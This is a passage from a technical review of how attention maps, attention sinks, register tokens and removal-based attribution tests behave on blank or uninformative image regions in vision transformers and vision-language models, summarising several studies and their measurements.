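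Transformers have many more routes from input to output, and a simple average of their attention works poorly. In *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model*, Kang, Han and colleagues (2026) tried to predict from attention how losing access to part of an image would affect a model. They studied four models that reason in text about pictures, and divided each picture into regions of similar content. They removed a region by setting all attention scores for its tokens to minus infinity in every layer and head of the language model, then measured how much less likely the model's original text became.

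Their predictor takes the average attention from a piece of text to a region, separately for each head, and combines these numbers using one learned weight per head. They trained it on 2,000 examples with 32 random combinations of removed regions each. For Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, the rank correlations with the true effects of removal were:

| Method | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.31 |
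| Attention averaged over all heads | 0.40 |
| Learned combination of heads | 0.72 |
| Best gradient-based method | 0.71 |

Random scores would normally have a correlation near zero, so the differences between the methods are more informative than the values. Plain averaging was only slightly better than chance, while the learned combination did as well as a method that took about 100 times as long. Attention weights therefore contain a good deal of information about causal effects, but the method for extracting it had to be learned from actual removals. A predictor trained on one type of task, such as mathematics, scored between 0.53 and 0.65 on other types.

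Blocking attention to a region doesn't require choosing a colour to replace it, so the method also works for blank regions. But the image encoder mixes information between patches before the language model receives them, so neighbouring patches may still carry information about a blocked region. The predictor also shares an assumption with ordinary attention maps, that a region with almost no attention has almost no effect. If a region gets almost no attention in any head, all the predictor's inputs for it are near zero, and so is its predicted effect.

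### Tests with labelled evidence

*CAR-MIL* (Chraki, Marza and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary attention pooling with a version trained to make its maps more reliable. Some of its tests use sets of handwritten digits, where the task's rules determine which digits count as evidence. In the "four bags" task, sets with an 8 but no 9 are class 1, sets with a 9 but no 8 are class 2, sets with both are class 3, and all others are class 0. In the "adjacent pairs" task, a set is positive if it contains two consecutive digits between 0 and 4, so a 4 counts as evidence only when the set also contains a 3.

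Their method adds a second set of attention scores, called counterfactual attention. Training keeps these scores close to the original ones while reducing support for the correct class. Items that gain weight in the second set should therefore be evidence against that class. Ordinary attention has no second set, so Chraki and colleagues treated the items with the lowest weights as evidence against the class. The scores below, out of 100, measure how well each ranking finds the labelled items.

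| Ranking | Adjacent pairs: supporting items | Adjacent pairs: supporting and opposing | Four bags: supporting items | Four bags: supporting and opposing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 54.2 | 54.2 | 30.6 | 31.2 |
| Ordinary attention | 76.9 | 61.5 | 86.8 | 53.1 |
| Ordinary model, tested on one item at a time | 78.5 | 78.5 | 87.9 | 87.7 |
| Counterfactually trained attention | 85.7 | 84.6 | 86.8 | 89.7 |

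In the four-bags task, counterfactual training improved only the detection of opposing digits, not supporting ones. Since the combined score is an average, ordinary attention must have scored about 19 on opposing digits alone, compared with about 32 for random ranking. This is probably because an 8 supports class 1 and opposes class 2, while attention gives it one high weight for all classes. A low weight is therefore a poor sign that an item counts against a class.

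On this task, feeding the ordinary model one digit at a time worked almost as well as the new training, so much of the missing information was already in the model. The new training had a clearer advantage on adjacent pairs, where a digit's meaning depends on the others. It also raised the model's own classification score there from 85.7 to 94.1.

A map can't raise any of these scores by showing that something is absent. In the four-bags task, class 0 means that a set has neither an 8 nor a 9, so either digit is evidence against class 0, but no digit is evidence for it. Similarly, a set with an 8 belongs to class 1 only because it has no 9, and the labels can't record this because they apply only to items in the set.

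### Taking a blank away or filling it in

Deleting a word, blocking a region and cutting a small weight all remove a position from the calculation. Removing a blank position shows whether the model's output depends on that position, which is different from whether it depends on the position being empty. Two earlier examples illustrate the difference: the head that detects a gap in a ring, and the classifier whose answer changes with the number of blanks.

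| Change | Ring with a gap: output of the head | Four inked patches and 192 blanks: probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.135 | 0.264 |
| Delete one blank or block attention to it | −0.143 | 0.265 |
| Cut all weights below a tenth of the largest | −0.143 | 0.924 |
| Fill one blank with ink | 0 | 0.315 |

In the ring, only filling the gap changes the answer, so the deletion test of Jain and Wallace and the threshold test of Mott and colleagues would both make the gap appear unused. The threshold test does detect the combined effect of many blanks, because it removes them all at once. Blocking a region, as Kang and colleagues do, would also detect this effect if the region included most of the blanks.

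Other designs miss the gap for different reasons. A gradient calculated with the attention weights held fixed leaves out every effect that works through the weights, and in the ring example the entire effect works through them. Shuffling the weights would change the ring head's output and could reverse its sign, but this would show only that the pattern of weights matters. Mott and colleagues also compared their attention maps with maps made by blurring one spot of the screen at a time. Blurring the inside of a uniform area leaves it unchanged, so the area stays dark on these maps however much the agent relies on it. They note that such methods cannot reveal decisions based on something absent from the frame.

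In one demonstration, Mott and colleagues pasted a fish into an empty area of the picture in *Seaquest*, a game in which the player's submarine shoots at fish. No fish had appeared at that time and place during training. The agent attended to the fish, moved towards it and fired. Because the fish existed only in the picture, it survived the shot, and the agent turned back and fired again. The agent's normal behaviour had therefore depended on that stretch of water being empty, whatever attention weight the water had before. A pasted object that the agent had not learned to shoot might have had no effect, so this kind of test shows only whether the agent relies on the absence of the particular object added.

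## Observations of trained vision transformers: heavy attention on blank background

In the attention maps of many large vision transformers, a few patches of sky, wall or other plain background are brighter than the object in the photograph, although they seem useless for naming it. According to the theory, however, training leaves blank patches with little attention weight unless their emptiness or position helps the model answer. In 2023, two research groups found that these networks treat some background patches specially from the middle layers onwards.

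### One pattern for uninformative regions

In *A sparse null code emerges in deep neural networks*, Robinson, Drenkow and colleagues (2023) recorded the vector of every patch in every layer of four image models. Three are transformers: a ViT-Base trained to classify ImageNet photographs, a ViT-Base trained to match photographs to their captions (CLIP), and the smaller Compact Convolutional Transformer (CCT). The fourth, ConvNext, is a convolutional network without attention.

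At a middle layer of each model, a few entries in the vectors of certain patches abruptly became very large, while the rest stayed close to zero. These patches kept this pattern in later layers and lay in the background or in large areas of even texture.

The pattern barely depended on the photograph. Robinson and colleagues took the most extreme patch vector from each image and found that the average correlation between these vectors was 0.996 in the CLIP model, 0.979 in CCT and 0.927 in the ImageNet ViT. A vector that is nearly the same over sky and over carpet seems to carry little information about either, so the researchers call it a null code and interpret it as marking regions that don't help identify the object.

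Layer normalisation lets the code act as a mask. The few huge entries enlarge the divisor applied to every entry in the patch's vector, so any remaining information about the patch's pixels has little effect on the next operation.

Robinson and colleagues judged by eye which regions were uninformative and did not measure attention weights. They did find that the query and key matrices are more closely tuned to the code than the value matrices are, which suggests that the code affects where attention goes more than what information it passes on. In ConvNext the code appeared at all background locations, so a network can mark its background without attention.

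### Long vectors in plain background

In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) studied the same phenomenon, starting from the attention maps. DINO's maps had been unusually clean, but those of its larger successor, DINOv2, had isolated bright spots. The spots coincided with tokens whose output vectors were about ten times as long as the others. Researchers call these high-norm tokens, because a vector's length is also called its norm.

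In the largest DINOv2 model, 2.37% of patch tokens were vectors with a length above 150, while most were below 100. These long vectors emerged around layer 15 of 40, and only after a third of the training. Of six DINOv2 sizes, the three largest had them. They also appeared in both the Base and other versions of OpenCLIP and DeiT-III, a vision transformer trained with labels.

Darcet and colleagues compared each patch with its four neighbours at the start of the network and found that high-norm tokens tended to come from patches that closely resembled their neighbours. This comparison measures redundancy rather than emptiness, so an even stretch of grass would count as redundant, just as a white wall would. High-norm tokens make up only about 2% of the total, so most background patches don't produce them.

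The researchers then trained simple linear models to predict various things from a single token's output vector.

| Predicted from one token | Ordinary patch | High-norm patch | Class token |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patch's position (accuracy) | 41.7% | 22.8% | – |
| The patch's pixels (error) | 18.4 | 25.2 | – |
| ImageNet class (accuracy) | 65.8% | 69.0% | 86.0% |
| Bird species (accuracy) | 18.6% | 84.9% | 91.3% |
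| Car model (accuracy) | 10.8% | 85.2% | 91.5% |

A high-norm token over a patch of sky thus contains less information about the sky than an ordinary token would, but often enough information about the whole image to identify which car is in it. Darcet and colleagues propose that large models learn to recognise redundant patches and reuse their tokens to store and process information about the whole image. On this view, a bright spot over the sky in the attention map marks a place where the class token takes in a summary of the image.

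To give the model another place to store this information, the researchers trained new models with register tokens, which the model discards at the end. The high-norm patches disappeared under all three training methods, and a single register was enough to remove the visible spots. ImageNet accuracy hardly changed. On one collection of photographs, the score of a method that finds objects without labels rose from 35.3 to 55.4 with DINOv2 but fell slightly with OpenCLIP, from 38.8 to 37.1.

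Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026), in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, repeated these tests on more models. They confirmed the main results for the largest DINOv2, but also found high-norm tokens in small models. OpenCLIP's Base version had at least as many as its much larger Huge version. The results differed for Swin and PVT, two transformers with a different layout. In PVT, high-norm tokens showed no link to redundant patches, and a linear model could predict their positions perfectly.

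Baxevanakis and colleagues also found that the attention map of the Large version of DINOv2 had bright spots at patches whose output vectors were of ordinary length. This may be because long vectors shrink sharply in this model's last layer, as Ma, Garg and Lucey (2026) measured in *Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing*. The last layer computes its attention before the vectors shrink, so its map can show a sink at a patch whose output vector is no longer long.

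### Why a head may need somewhere to put its weight

Attention weights must sum to 1, so a head cannot switch off when it has nothing useful to add, but it can get nearly the same effect by giving most of its weight to a position with a short value vector. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, describes this as a widely discussed explanation of attention sinks. This explanation also fits the earlier finding that BERT's heavily attended separator token has short value vectors.

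Liu (2026), in *Sparse attention 5*, reproduced the effect in a very small model with one attention layer and no position embeddings. The model had to predict the next token in sequences whose tokens were drawn independently, so no earlier token could help. When every sequence began with the same marker, the marker became a sink, absorbing much of the attention. When Liu removed the marker, the most frequent ordinary tokens became sinks. In a second task, where the next token depended on the current one, the model attended almost entirely to the current token. The sinks in the first task therefore formed because no token, including the marker, held information that helped the prediction.

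Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort (2023), in *Quantizable Transformers*, found the same pattern in a small ViT with 22 million parameters. After the next-to-last layer, the vectors for some uninformative patches, such as those in the background, had extreme entries. A head in the last layer gave these patches most of its attention, and their value vectors were shorter than those of other patches. The values were not as close to zero as in BERT, so the head's output would have been small but not negligible.

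Their account also explains the extreme entries. To take nearly all the weight, a sink needs a much higher score than every other position. If 195 other patches score 0, a sink needs a score of about 5.3 to get half the weight and 9.9 to get 99%. Layer normalisation limits how large a token's entries can be when the model computes its key, so the preceding layer has to produce very large entries for such a margin. Softmax never reaches exact zeros, so a gradient towards a larger margin always remains, and the entries keep growing during training.

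Bondarenko and colleagues tested this account by giving heads another way to add nothing. They stretched the softmax weights slightly and cut off everything below zero, so that small weights became exactly zero. In BERT, one version of this change reduced the largest activation from 735 to 20, and the model predicted missing words slightly better. The extreme values therefore seem to arise largely because ordinary softmax can't set weights to exactly zero.

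### Sinks that add nothing and sinks that share information

A head that adds nothing and a head that reads a summary of the image can have identical attention maps. In *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) distinguish the two by the sink's value vector. They call a sink with a value vector near zero a NOP, after the computer instruction that does nothing. A broadcast sink has a value vector of ordinary length, so every token that attends to it receives the same addition.

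If a head gives nearly all its weight to one position and still adds almost nothing, that position, called the sink, must have a short value vector. Fesser and colleagues prove that if every query gives the sink at least 95% of its weight, and the head's output is at most 5% of the length of the longest value vector, then the sink's value vector is at most 10.5% of that length.

The largest DINOv2 model contains both types. In its early and middle layers, many sinks have values less than a fifth as long as is typical. Sinks with values of ordinary length are concentrated in the deeper layers. Fesser and colleagues then changed the sinks and measured the effect on the final patch vectors:

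- **NOP-like sinks.** Setting the value to zero had little effect. Blocking attention to the sink had a much larger one, presumably because the weight then moved to positions with real content.
- **Broadcast-like sinks.** Setting the value to zero or blocking attention changed the final vectors substantially. Using the sink's value from another photograph changed them much less than using an ordinary patch's value did.

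A position can therefore matter to a model because it passes nothing on, and deleting such a sink would change the output.

The exchange between photographs complicates Darcet and colleagues' interpretation. If another image's value works almost as well, the tested heads mostly pass on a vector that all images share, not a summary of the current one. *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features* (Lappe and Giese, 2025) explains how a token can look the same for every image and still contain information about each. In the largest DINOv2 with registers, the longest register vector had an average cosine similarity of 0.9989 between images, mainly because of a few huge entries. Layer normalisation scales these entries down before the next attention step, and the key and value matrices can filter them out and use smaller entries that differ between images.

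A few large entries could also dominate the correlation of 0.996 between null codes, so the same caution applies there. The linear models of Darcet and colleagues show that sink tokens contain information about the image, but they don't show how much of that information a given head uses.

Fesser and colleagues also trained a large ViT with gates that let each head reduce its own output. NOP-like sinks fell from 0.25 per image to none, which supports the softmax explanation. But broadcast-like sinks rose from 0.09 to 3.80 per image. Gates remove one reason for sinks, but the model may still use other sinks to share information between tokens.

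### What turns a patch into a sink

*Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* tested whether the few neurons that produce OpenCLIP's long vectors also determine which patch becomes a sink. For each neuron, the researchers copied its highest activation to a chosen patch and set its other activations to zero. The long vector and the class token's attention moved to that patch. The researchers could also place several sinks in a chosen pattern, such as a heart.

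*Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* then moves the sinks out of the image by adding one extra token, initialized to zeros, and activating the neurons that produce the sinks there instead. Without retraining, the attention maps became about as clean as those of a model trained with registers, and OpenCLIP's accuracy on ImageNet did not change. When the researchers switched these neurons off without moving their activations elsewhere, accuracy dropped by about 20%. This suggests that the model depends on having a sink, but that the sink can be outside the image.

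*Anatomy of Attention Sinks in Vision Transformers*, an online analysis of five families of models, examines which property of a sink attracts attention. In DINOv2, swapping the directions of the keys between sinks and other patches moved 99% of the attention. Swapping only the keys' lengths changed less than 2%, and making the vectors of other patches 50 times as long did not attract attention to them, because layer normalisation removes most differences in length before the model computes the keys. Activating the neurons in OpenCLIP changes a token's direction as well as its length, so they probably also attract attention through the change in direction.

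*Anatomy of Attention Sinks in Vision Transformers* also challenges the idea that sinks look for blank background. In the DINOv2 model it examined, the sinks were the same four patches in the top left corner of every image. When the position embeddings of corner and centre patches changed places, the sinks moved to the centre:

| | Attention received by corner patches | Attention received by centre patches |
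|---|---|---|
| Original model | 80.3 | 1.0 |
| Position embeddings exchanged | 1.7 | 79.8 |

An even distribution would give each patch a value of 1. SigLIP also had four fixed sinks in the bottom left corner, which fits the position-driven sinks that Larchenko and colleagues found in their robot. The corners of photographs often contain plain background, so a fixed sink could easily be mistaken for a response to blankness.

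Results for DINOv2 still conflict. The corner sinks and their long vectors were in a Base-sized model, but neither Darcet and colleagues nor Baxevanakis and colleagues found high-norm tokens at that size. In CLIP, the same analysis found that the class token was the main sink, except in the middle layers, where some patches that varied from image to image replaced it. Zeroing up to eight of these patches left accuracy at about 54%. This is compatible with the 20% loss in OpenCLIP, because that experiment suppressed the whole mechanism, whereas this one left other sinks, including the class token, in place.

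#### Reading the class token

Ma and colleagues looked for an earlier cause in the Large version of DINOv2, using 100 photographs with outlined objects. They selected background patches that received more attention from the class token in the last layer than any object patch did. These patches began to attend strongly to the class token around layer 13. Their vectors grew sharply from about layer 17, and the class token's attention to them became prominent between layers 18 and 20. This order suggests that the patches first copy global information from the class token, which later retrieves it from them.

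To test this, Ma and colleagues limited how much weight any patch could give the class token. They did not directly change how the class token distributes its own attention.

| Highest weight a patch could give the class token | Length of the bright background tokens | Attention to bright background | Attention to other background | Attention to objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 523 | 28.6% | 22.1% | 41.5% |
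| 0.2 | 289 | 21.6% | 27.1% | 41.9% |
| 0.1 | 173 | 13.9% | 29.3% | 45.0% |
| 0 | 124 | 11.5% | 30.1% | 45.0% |

In the unchanged model, just over half of the class token's attention in the last layer went to the background. Completely blocking patches from attending to the class token shortened the bright tokens' vectors by 76% and reduced the attention they received by about 60%. Patches' attention to the class token is therefore one cause of these sinks, but it cannot be the only one, because the bright tokens' vectors were still more than twice as long as those of other background patches.

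Much of the freed attention moved to other background patches, so the map still didn't show the object alone. Blocking the route improved the patch vectors for finding objects, but on one set of photographs the success rate rose only from 60.1% to 61.7%. The version trained with registers reached 65.6%. Ma and colleagues got further gains by also adjusting the model's weights, but they have not yet trained a model from scratch without this route.

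### Clean maps that omit the main source

Registers make attention maps look cleaner, but not necessarily more faithful. Lappe and Giese studied four sizes of DINOv2 with registers. They let the class token in the last layer attend only to patches or only to registers, and compared its output with the usual one. In the two smaller models, patches alone produced nearly the same output. In the two larger models they no longer did, and in the largest, registers alone came closer to the usual output than patches alone.

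In one example from the largest model, the map over the patches looked clean and sensible. But the patches' combined contribution had a cosine similarity of −0.0092 with the layer's total output, so the map showed which patches dominated a contribution that was almost unrelated to that output. Fesser and colleagues also found that registers become sinks of both types, so adding registers moves the sinks without removing them.

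Models without registers have a similar shortcut, because the residual connection adds the class token's previous state to the output of the last layer's attention. In the largest DINOv2, this previous state is already close to the final result. The last layer makes only small corrections, and its attention map shows where those corrections come from. Lappe and Giese did not find this problem in the small and base models, so last-layer maps from those models are more trustworthy.

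Shi, Yu and Yang (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, argue that high-norm tokens are only one symptom of a wider tendency. They measured the cosine similarity between each patch's final vector and the class token, which is different from the attention weight. On photographs with one labelled object, the most similar patch lay within the box around the object in 42.7% of cases for a ViT and 41.5% for a ViT with registers, compared with 68.4% for a convolutional ResNet.

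Shi and colleagues then masked the input patches whose final vectors had been most similar to the class token. Masking half of them hardly affected the ViT's accuracy, whereas masking the least similar patches lowered it sharply. The background tokens must therefore have obtained their information about the object from other patches. When the researchers restricted attention to small windows in every layer of another ViT, the most similar patch fell within the object's box in 59.8% of cases, up from 50.1%. Classification accuracy dropped from 72.3% to 63.9%, so the exchange of information that makes the map misleading also helps the model classify images.

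### Vision-language models

In a vision-language model, an image encoder passes tokens to a language model, which answers questions about the image. The language model usually has its own sink in the text, often the first token. Some image tokens also become sinks, and Su and colleagues report that these occur on patches with little information. *BOS Summary* (2026) describes earlier work that distinguishes sinks inherited from the image encoder from those that arise in the language model. It also cites evidence of a trade-off between a sink's help with the overall scene and the use of precise local detail.

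The choice of layer affects how strongly these sinks dominate a map. *SAGE* (2026) plotted one model's attention for three different prompts. The early and final layers attended to nearly the same image regions each time, while attention in the middle layers changed with the prompt.

In *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on questions about small details in photographs. They defined an image sink as a token that lies outside the object the question asks about and gets at least 100 times the attention it would get if attention on the image were spread evenly. Seven models had strong sinks. In Qwen3-VL-8B, about four tokens per image received 66% of the attention on the image.

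The share of image attention that sinks held depended more on the language model than on the picture. In two models with the same image encoder but different language models, sinks held 2% and 24% of the attention on the image. In every model with strong sinks, the sinks' keys were closely aligned with the text sink's key. When Zhang and colleagues gave eight random image tokens the text sink's key, those tokens took over 90% of the attention on the image. With a random key of the same length, they took at most 9%. *Beyond the Sink Token* (2026) similarly reports that in four models, copying a sink's key to another token transferred the sink's attention, but copying its value did not.

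Zhang and colleagues then removed the sinks by changing their keys along this one direction. In four models whose layers can all attend to the whole prompt, the text sink's share of the question's attention rose by 10 to 21 percentage points, while attention to the relevant object stayed the same. Accuracy changed by no more than three points, because the sinks had contributed little. They held 29% to 77% of the attention on the image but supplied only 3% to 16% of the length of the attention output.

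The attention maps, in contrast, changed a great deal. Before the edit, the brightest image token never lay on the object. Afterwards it did in 16% to 72% of the images, depending on the model, although the object had gained no attention. This matters for software that uses attention maps to decide where to zoom in. With Qwen3-VL-8B, zooming in on the brightest area missed the object 78% of the time with the original map and 10% with the edited one.

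Gemma-4 is an exception. Most of its layers can attend only to recent tokens, and the text sink is often too far back. Image tokens act as sinks instead, but their value vectors are of ordinary length and they dominate the layers' attention output. Removing these sinks changed the model's answers more and did not make the attention map cleaner. When the researchers shrank the image so that these layers could reach the text sink, between a third and half of the question's attention in them returned to the text.

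### A zero input and a rewritten token

The theory's zero key and zero value describe a blank patch in a single, simplified attention layer. In a deep transformer, the patch's pixels determine only part of the initial token, which also includes a position embedding. By the middle layers, the token has gained information from other tokens and the output of several MLP layers, so its key can match most queries even though the patch is blank.

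*Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* shows that an extra token can enter the network as zeros and still become a strong sink once a few neurons rewrite it. The researchers forced those neurons to activate, so the experiment doesn't show that training would turn a zero patch into a sink.

The theory of training still applies if "position" means a token rather than the image region it covers. A token over the sky can gain weight because it holds a useful summary of the car below. A token with a value near zero can gain weight because attending to it reduces a head's harmful contribution. In a deep network, unlike in the single layer, earlier layers can learn to give a blank patch a suitable key.

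In deeper layers, a uniform region can also contain both dark and bright patches. Suppose the sky covers 80 of 196 patches in a photograph. Two of these have become sinks with a score of 6, the other 78 score 0, and the 116 patches outside the sky score 1. Each sink then gets 33.6% of the attention weight, each other sky patch gets 0.08%, and each patch outside the sky gets 0.23%. The sinks have about 400 times the weight of neighbouring patches with identical pixels. A heatmap would show two bright squares, and everything else, including the object, would look almost equally dark.

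The attention pooling of Ilse and colleagues is closer to the theory, because each item's vector comes from that item alone. If a blank tile has a high weight in such a model, its own content must have produced the score, although the match may still be accidental. The tile's vector cannot contain a summary of the other tiles.

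## Removal tests: finding out whether a blank region matters

A removal test changes one region of the input and records how far the output moves. The most common version paints the region black. For a model $f$, an image $x$ and a region $R$ that the test overwrites with colour $c$, the score is

$$I(R) = f(x) - f(x_{R \leftarrow c}).$$

If $R$ already has colour $c$, as when a test paints a black region black, this is zero for every model, even one with random weights. The result is therefore no evidence about what the model used.

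Painting a region black to test whether it matters can mislead, as a dataset in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) shows. It contains pictures of handwritten digits in which the brightness of the top left corner is set to 255 × y/9, where y is the digit. A network trained on these pictures was over 99% accurate and relied heavily on the corner. In a picture of a 0, the corner is already black, like the rest of the background, so painting it black changes nothing. A 9 has a white corner, and painting it black turns it into the mark for a 0, so the test adds false evidence as well as removing true evidence.

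### The same blind spot in attribution methods

Integrated Gradients could not show the missing green pixel because it has the same flaw. With $x'$ as the baseline image, the score of pixel $i$ is

$$\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\,d\alpha .$$

With a black baseline, the first factor is zero for every black pixel. Sturmfels and colleagues found that the method therefore left the black parts of a killer whale dark. They compare this to a medical model that uses blood sugar levels, where a baseline of zero gives no importance to a level of zero, even though that level would be fatal. The scores of all pixels still sum to $f(x) - f(x')$, so the other pixels get the credit for the whole difference and the map can look complete.

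Gradient times input, which multiplies each pixel's value by the gradient of the output, has the same flaw for pixels with a value of zero. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a classifier that recognises a black ball on a white background. If black is 0, the map can never highlight the ball. The paper also gives a reason to multiply by the pixel's value. In a linear model, weight times value is exactly what a pixel adds to the score.

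But that contribution depends on where the pixel scale starts. Suppose a linear model reads pixels between 0 and 1. Subtracting 1 from every pixel and adding the sum of the weights to the model's bias leaves all its outputs unchanged, but a black pixel's value is now −1, so its score changes from 0 to minus its weight. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) tested explanations with shifts of this kind in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*. The shift changed the explanations from gradient times input and from methods that use a vector of zeros as the reference point. Explanations that used a black image as the reference stayed the same, because the image's values shift along with the data, but they still give black pixels a score of zero.

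The plain gradient isn't multiplied by the pixel's value, so it can highlight a black pixel. However, it measures only the effect of brightening the pixel very slightly, and a network's output often barely responds to small changes in a pixel even when it depends heavily on that pixel.

Sturmfels and colleagues compare several other baselines:

- **The most distant valid image** turns black into white, so no pixel matches it. But it preserves much of the original picture in reverse, which makes it a poor stand-in for missing information.
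- **A blurred copy** favours fine detail, so large uniform areas stay dark.
- **Random noise** can match a pixel by chance, which averaging over many noise images corrects.
- **Real training images**, also averaged, compare each pixel with what usually appears there.

Expected gradients, which averages over training images, removes the blind spot for a region that is blank in this image but usually has content, though not for a border that is black in every training image. *Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023) also reports that the method often overstates the importance of irrelevant background.

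Researchers often use removal tests to judge attribution methods, but a method can score well because it and the test both ignore the same pixels. In a linear model, replacing pixel $i$ with zero lowers the output by $w_i x_i$, which is exactly gradient times input. Adding uniform random noise between 0 and 1 instead changes the output by $w_i/2$ on average, which depends only on the gradient. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, prove that the way pixels are changed determines which methods score best. Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients are among the methods with the best possible deletion score when pixels are set to zero, while the plain gradient is best with uniform noise. A method that gives zero-valued pixels no weight can therefore get the best score on a zero-fill test, because setting those pixels to zero changes nothing.

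The choice of fill also matters in large networks. Picard and colleagues compared more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 photographs with a ResNet-50, and the methods' ranking on the deletion test changed considerably with the fill. The same happened with a vision transformer.

### What each replacement asks

A test has to change a blank region to reveal anything about it, and different changes test different things. The two worked examples show this with the attention head that detects a gap in a ring and the image whose 192 blank patches dilute the output of four inked patches. The table treats the four inked patches as identical. Half-strength ink has half the pixel values of full ink, so it scores 1.5 instead of 3.

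| Change to the blank region | Question | Ring: output of the head | 192 blanks: output as a fraction of the ink average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | −0.135 | 0.295 |
| Paint it black | None, as the input stays the same | −0.135 | 0.295 |
| Delete its tokens or block all attention to them | Does the model need these tokens? | −0.143 | 1.00 |
| Fill it with half-strength ink | Would middling content change the output? | −0.108 | 0.54 |
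| Fill it with full ink | Does it matter that this pattern is absent here? | 0 | 1.00 |

Deleting all 192 blanks raises the output about 3.4-fold, and filling the gap reverses the answer about the ring, although neither region stood out on the attention map.

The half-strength ink moves the ring's output only a fifth of the way to zero, so a later layer would probably still detect a gap. A researcher who tried only that fill might conclude that the gap hardly matters. In the other image, deletion and full ink give the same output for different reasons. Deletion removes the blanks from the softmax denominator, while full ink turns them into 192 more copies of the evidence.

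In a single layer, deleting a token and blocking attention to it are the same operation. In a deep network, deletion removes the token from the start, while blocking can begin at a later layer, after other tokens have already attended to it, or affect only one route, such as attention from the class token to the region. Blocking can therefore help locate where the model draws information from the region, but a small effect may only mean that the information had already moved to other tokens.

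The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) warns that replacing pixels with their mean, or with any other fixed value, does not necessarily remove information. It recommends blurring, or inpainting, in which a second model fills in plausible content. But blurring barely changes a blank region, and inpainting may well leave an empty box on a form empty.

A blank region can be filled with a pattern from another class to test whether the model's answer depends on that pattern being absent. For example, the test might put a signature into an empty box, whereas filling the box with an average colour can't show whether the missing signature matters. *GANMEX* addresses this type of question by using a generative network to produce one-versus-one attributions, which explain why a model predicted one class rather than another. The result applies only to the pattern tested, so a model whose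 answer doesn't change when a tick is pasted in might still respond to a signature.

### Images unlike the training data

Removal can also change the output because the edited image is unlike the images the model was trained on. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, call this distortion missingness bias. They removed 16 by 16 pixel patches from 10,000 ImageNet photographs, at random or in order of relevance. For a ResNet-50, they painted the patches black. For a ViT-S, a vision transformer of similar size, they dropped the patches' tokens after adding the position embeddings, so the remaining tokens kept their original position information.

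With half of each image painted black, the ResNet's predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton, which are reasonable descriptions of a grid of black squares. Its predictions changed quickly even when the least relevant patches were blacked out first. Once a quarter of the image was black, its new predictions had little connection with the original ones. The ViT usually kept its prediction after large parts of the image were removed, and when the prediction changed, the new class was normally related to the old one.

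This comparison changes the network and the removal method at the same time, so Jain and colleagues also painted patches black for the ViT. This produced much less bias than in the ResNet, and dropping the tokens reduced it further, so part of the advantage comes from the architecture. Using the dataset's mean colour or random colours instead of black made little difference to the ResNet. Blurring reduced the bias, but people could still roughly recognise fully blurred images.

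The bias also affected explanations. Jain and colleagues used LIME, a method that hides random combinations of patches and estimates each patch's importance from the outputs. They repeated it with eight different colours filling the hidden patches. For the ResNet, the most important patches under one colour matched those under another only slightly better than random choices would. The ViT's explanations necessarily agreed perfectly when the researchers dropped tokens, because dropping a token involves no colour. Removing the patches that LIME ranked highest provides stronger evidence. This changed the ViT's predictions faster than removing random patches did, whereas for the ResNet the two were about equally fast.

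Token deletion is a better default for transformers, but it removes a blank region's share of attention as well as its content. In the ink example, removing that share alone more than triples the output. The photographs in this study were not chosen to test answers that depend on empty space, so the ViT's stability doesn't rule out such effects.

Another remedy is to retrain the model on images with missing patches. In the same study, retraining with half the patches removed greatly reduced the ResNet's bias and hardly changed the ViT. But the retrained network is not the one the researcher set out to explain. It may also treat blank regions differently, since training on random black squares can teach a model to ignore black regions, including real ones that carry information.

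#### Later work

Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, show that overwriting patches instead of dropping them can still seriously distort a transformer's predictions. Their ViT correctly found a tumour in a brain scan but switched to "healthy" when they set irrelevant patches to zero, with the tumour still visible. The shift towards "healthy" persisted when they avoided the central patches, where a tumour is most likely.

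They correct the bias without changing the network by adding a small linear layer after it. The layer takes the network's class scores for an edited image and is trained to match the network's prediction for the unedited image. This often worked as well as methods that need more computation, although retraining gave the lowest bias on the brain scans. Built-in handling of missing data did not always help, and it sometimes made the bias worse in XGBoost, a decision-tree method that accepts missing values directly.

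The correction can't help when a test overwrites black patches with black, because the network's scores are the same before and after the edit. Sridhar and colleagues note that some of the scan patches they overwrote were already black. If half of a scan is black and a test overwrites half of its patches at random, only a quarter of the scan changes on average. Two scans with the same share of patches overwritten can therefore change by very different amounts.

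Picard and colleagues looked for a fill that removes information while keeping the image close to the network's training data. None of the existing fills they tested did both. When most of these fills covered a whole image, the network still confidently predicted a class. This is a particular problem for insertion tests, which start from a fully filled image and restore the most important pixels first. About 80% of the insertion score accumulated while the images were still far from ordinary ones. The researchers propose generating a fill for each network that brings the activations before its classifier close to zero. This balances the two goals better, but it measures importance against a fill that is specific to one network and may not look blank to a person.

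### Redundant patches and swapped activations

Testing patches one at a time can miss the effect of a large region, even with a good fill. In *Causal Attribution via Activation Patching*, Izadi, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) point out that if several patches hold the same evidence, removing one hardly changes the output, so each looks unimportant. The same happens with blanks. Deleting one of the 192 blank patches raises the output fraction by about 0.0011. Adding up 192 such effects gives 0.21, only about 30% of the 0.705 increase from deleting all the blanks together.

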